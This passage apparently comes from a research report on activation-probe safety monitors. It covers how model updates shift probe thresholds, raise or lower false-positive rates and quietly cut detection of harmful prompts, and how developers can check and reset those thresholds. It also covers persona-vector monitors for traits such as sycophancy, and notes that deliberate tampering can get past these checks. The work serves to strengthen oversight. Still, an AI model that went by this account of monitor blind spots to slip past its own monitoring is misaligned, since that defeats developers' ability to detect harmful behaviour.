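| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
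| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The ratio of these rates differs slightly from the 17.4 in the table, which is an average of ratios over many random divisions of the harmless prompts. At a nearby layer, the same update made the probe flag 48% of safe but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 5%. The failure in the last row is more dangerous because nobody complains about missing alarms. The monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, while its AUC fell by only 0.004.

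General measures of similarity between the two models didn't predict these failures either. CKA, one such measure, was at least 0.99 at every layer tested between the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models, yet the false-positive rate tripled. The problem extends beyond linear probes, since a small neural network used as the probe failed closed in seven of the nine first-phase cases.

### Which updates move the threshold most

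The OLMo-2 rows suggest that SFT on a base model changes the scores a lot and that later stages hardly change them. Shire and Kim tested four later stages, two in OLMo-2 and two in Tulu 3, another open model. The false-positive rate in these stages stayed between 0.78 and 1.06 times its earlier value. Directions also turned most at SFT.

However, the step from base to SFT also changed the input from plain text to the chat template. The input differed between the two phases too, since chat models received plain text in the first and mostly their own templates in the second. Shire and Kim therefore don't attribute the higher failure rate in the first phase to the kind of update.

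A second group independently reached a similar conclusion. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* also applied a 5% threshold from one OLMo-3-7B or Apertus-8B checkpoint to the others and to fine-tunes of the final model. The threshold drifted, but less when the starting checkpoint had already been post-trained.

Changing which token positions a probe reads can even reverse the direction of the drift. When Shire and Kim used only the last position of the chat prompt instead of the average over the user's message, the false-positive rate after OLMo-2's SFT fell to about half its old value instead of rising nearly sixfold. For the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, it fell to a quarter instead of staying level. They also reselected the layer for this test, so the position may not be the only cause, but a developer still can't assume that two probes on the same model will drift the same way.

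The false-positive rate also depends on the training data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA on general instructions and on two sets of safety data. After 25 steps on the cleaner safety set, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions. After 100 steps, the rate for the safety set had fallen to about 10 times the target. The safety training seems to have moved harmless prompts towards the harmful side of the probe, although each figure comes from a single training run. Duan's refusal-compliance probe kept its AUC after safety training, but this result suggests that its original threshold might not have remained valid.

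### Probes that keep their AUC on distilled models

Tsatsos concluded that base-model probes can be reused because their AUC held up on reasoning models distilled from the same bases, even on prompts from a source not used to train the probes. The probes' default threshold is a score of zero, which corresponds to a 50% estimated probability of harm. At that threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign but dangerous-sounding requests when run on the base models, and 38% to 68% of the same requests when run on the distilled models.

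A threshold can also fail without any change to the model. Tsatsos set a threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in the training set, but it caught only 19% to 34% of unsafe prompts from another source. Anyone testing a threshold after an update therefore needs to keep the type of input constant, or they could mistake the effect of different data for the effect of the update.

### Explaining the drift with a mean and a spread

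Shire and Kim tested whether updates simply slide and stretch the harmless scores, as in the arithmetic above. They took each old score x and moved it to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They then counted how many of the moved scores reached the threshold. In the second phase, this gave the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 combinations of update and layer. Using the shift in the mean alone worked in 46. They had written down their predictions for this test before seeing any of the scores.

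The success is less impressive than it sounds because the rate hardly changed in 41 of the 63 combinations. In the other 22, the full model was close enough in 17 and the shift alone in 9. The full model also uses scores from after the update, so it can explain the drift but not forecast it.

It does lead to a useful check that needs no labels beyond those on the original harmless prompts. The developer runs the stored prompts through the updated model and computes

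G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)],

the estimated false-positive rate after the update divided by the estimated rate before it, where T is the threshold. With T at 2.33, a shift of 0.5 and a spread of 1.2, G is about 6.4. Shire and Kim raise a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. They tried this and three other checks on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first phase. In about two thirds of these, the real false-positive rate had doubled or halved.

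| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Has AUC dropped by 0.05 or fallen below 0.70? | 2% | 100% |
| Estimate G from the mean and spread | 92% | 90% |
| Count the stored prompts over the threshold | 94% | 89% |
| Test for any change in the distribution of scores | 97% | 54% |

The first check uses Duan's criteria for a stale probe and misses almost everything because it measures ranking. Counting the stored prompts above the threshold is simpler than estimating G and works about as well with 1,000 prompts, but it becomes unreliable with fewer. A 1% threshold leaves about ten of 1,000 prompts above it, and that number can vary by about three from chance. With 200 prompts, only two are above it, and G separated damaged from undamaged cases better than counting did.

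### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can choose a new threshold from the same stored scores. In the first phase of Shire and Kim's study, this brought the average rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine cases.

Resetting the threshold doesn't restore the original detection rate. In the Mistral example, the old threshold caught 79% of harmful prompts after the update, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With the false-positive rate back at 1%, the monitor caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. Duan's results also show that AUC can understate such losses. For the high-stakes monitor, the median AUC fell by 0.014, while the median share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

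The stored prompts must resemble the inputs the monitor will see. *The Base Case* found that resetting the threshold worked only with harmless inputs from the population used to validate the original one. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts in one dataset flagged 31% of the safe but alarming prompts in another. Even probes trained on the model itself flagged 27%, so most of the error came from the mismatch in data and very little from moving the probe.

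A developer could set the new threshold using live traffic instead of stored prompts, choosing the value that keeps the overall share of alarms constant. This works only if the share of harmful messages is also constant. When Shire and Kim simulated a rise in that share from 1% to 5%, this method raised the threshold, and the monitor then caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

Realignment, which maps the new activations back to the old ones, doesn't remove the need for this step. Shire and Kim applied it to 27 updates and fine-tunes, and the AUC stayed acceptable in all of them, as it had without realignment. But the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 with a general linear map, and in 13 with a map restricted to rotations. This may be because a map fitted by least squares pulls its outputs towards their average, which narrows the spread of the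 scores. Narrowing it by 15% would be enough to turn a 1% false-positive rate into 0.3%. Shire and Kim's tests of this explanation gave mixed results.

Shire and Kim also found that deliberate tampering can get past these checks, so developers should control who can alter the updates and the stored prompts.

### Thresholds on a character direction

None of these studies set a threshold on a persona vector or the Assistant Axis, so the consequences for character monitors are partly inferred. The same arithmetic applies to those monitors and to activation capping, whose floor is also a fixed setting that can become wrong when projections shift. Resetting the threshold, like realignment, risks hiding a real change, because the updated model's replies may actually be more sycophantic or malicious.

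In the earlier example, the model's ordinary replies project to 1 on an evil vector on average before fine-tuning and to 4 afterwards. If the standard deviation is 1 throughout, a threshold of 3.33 flags 1% of replies before fine-tuning and 75% after it. Resetting the threshold on the new replies would raise it to 6.33 and bring the alarms back to 1%. If the model has become malicious, the developer would then be using its malicious behavior as the baseline for normal replies.

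To narrow down the cause, the developer can keep a set of harmless replies from the old model and run that exact text through the new one. If the stored replies score as before while the new replies score higher, the model is probably writing differently. If the stored replies also score higher, the representation may have shifted, or the fine-tune may have strengthened a persona that is now active whatever the text, as may have happened with the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o. The developer can tell which only by judging a sample of new replies for the trait.

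Labels from one model are a poor substitute for labels from another. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* tested whether probes could predict when a model would change its answer to match the user's bias. Moving a difference-of-means probe, the same kind of direction as a persona vector, from one model to another lowered its AUC from 0.78 to 0.71. On prompts where the bias pointed away from the right answer, nearly all of the loss came from the models giving in on different prompts, so the old labels were wrong for the new model. The test used separate models rather than versions of one model, and it covered only 32 claims. But Huang and Cai found similar changes within OLMo-3, where the SFT model's behavior only moderately predicted which moral scenarios the final model gave way on.

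The table below gives a reasonable minimum for a monitor built on a persona vector. "Flag rate" means the share of replies that score above the threshold.

| Update | Checks without new labels | Checks with newly judged replies |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Flag rate on stored harmless replies | A sample of new replies if the flag rate has moved |
| DPO or RLVR after SFT | Flag rate on stored and new replies | How often the trait appears, and the share of those replies caught |
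| LoRA fine-tune on a narrow subject | Flag rate on stored and new replies, near and far from the training subject | The same, plus the old vector's AUC |
| SFT on a base model, or a new generation of model | Flag rate on stored replies | A new vector and threshold, compared with the old ones |

Quantization needs the least checking because it rarely lowered the AUC of Duan's probes, but Duan didn't measure false-positive rates at a fixed threshold, so those still need to be checked. After DPO and RLVR, a steady flag rate on stored replies doesn't show that the model's character is unchanged, because behaviour can change a lot while activations barely move. In preliminary tests by Tsatsos, models trained by reinforcement learning alone had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosine similarities of at least 0.9998. Yet Blank and colleagues found more sycophancy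 in OLMo-3 after DPO, and Yang and colleagues found more after RLVR.

Fitting a new vector is most worthwhile after heavy training, partly because the new vector may be better than the old one ever was. Continued pretraining can also bring this improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, the error of newly trained truth probes fell by about 30% between the end of OLMo-3's main pretraining stage and the released base model.

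The labelled checks need fewer examples than setting the threshold does. With 100 replies that show the trait, the standard error of the measured share caught is at most five percentage points, small enough to detect a fall from 74% to 37%. Finding 100 such replies may be hard if the model rarely shows the trait. Developers can prompt the updated model to express it, as researchers do when they build persona vectors, but a monitor that catches prompted sycophancy may still miss sycophancy that arises unprompted.
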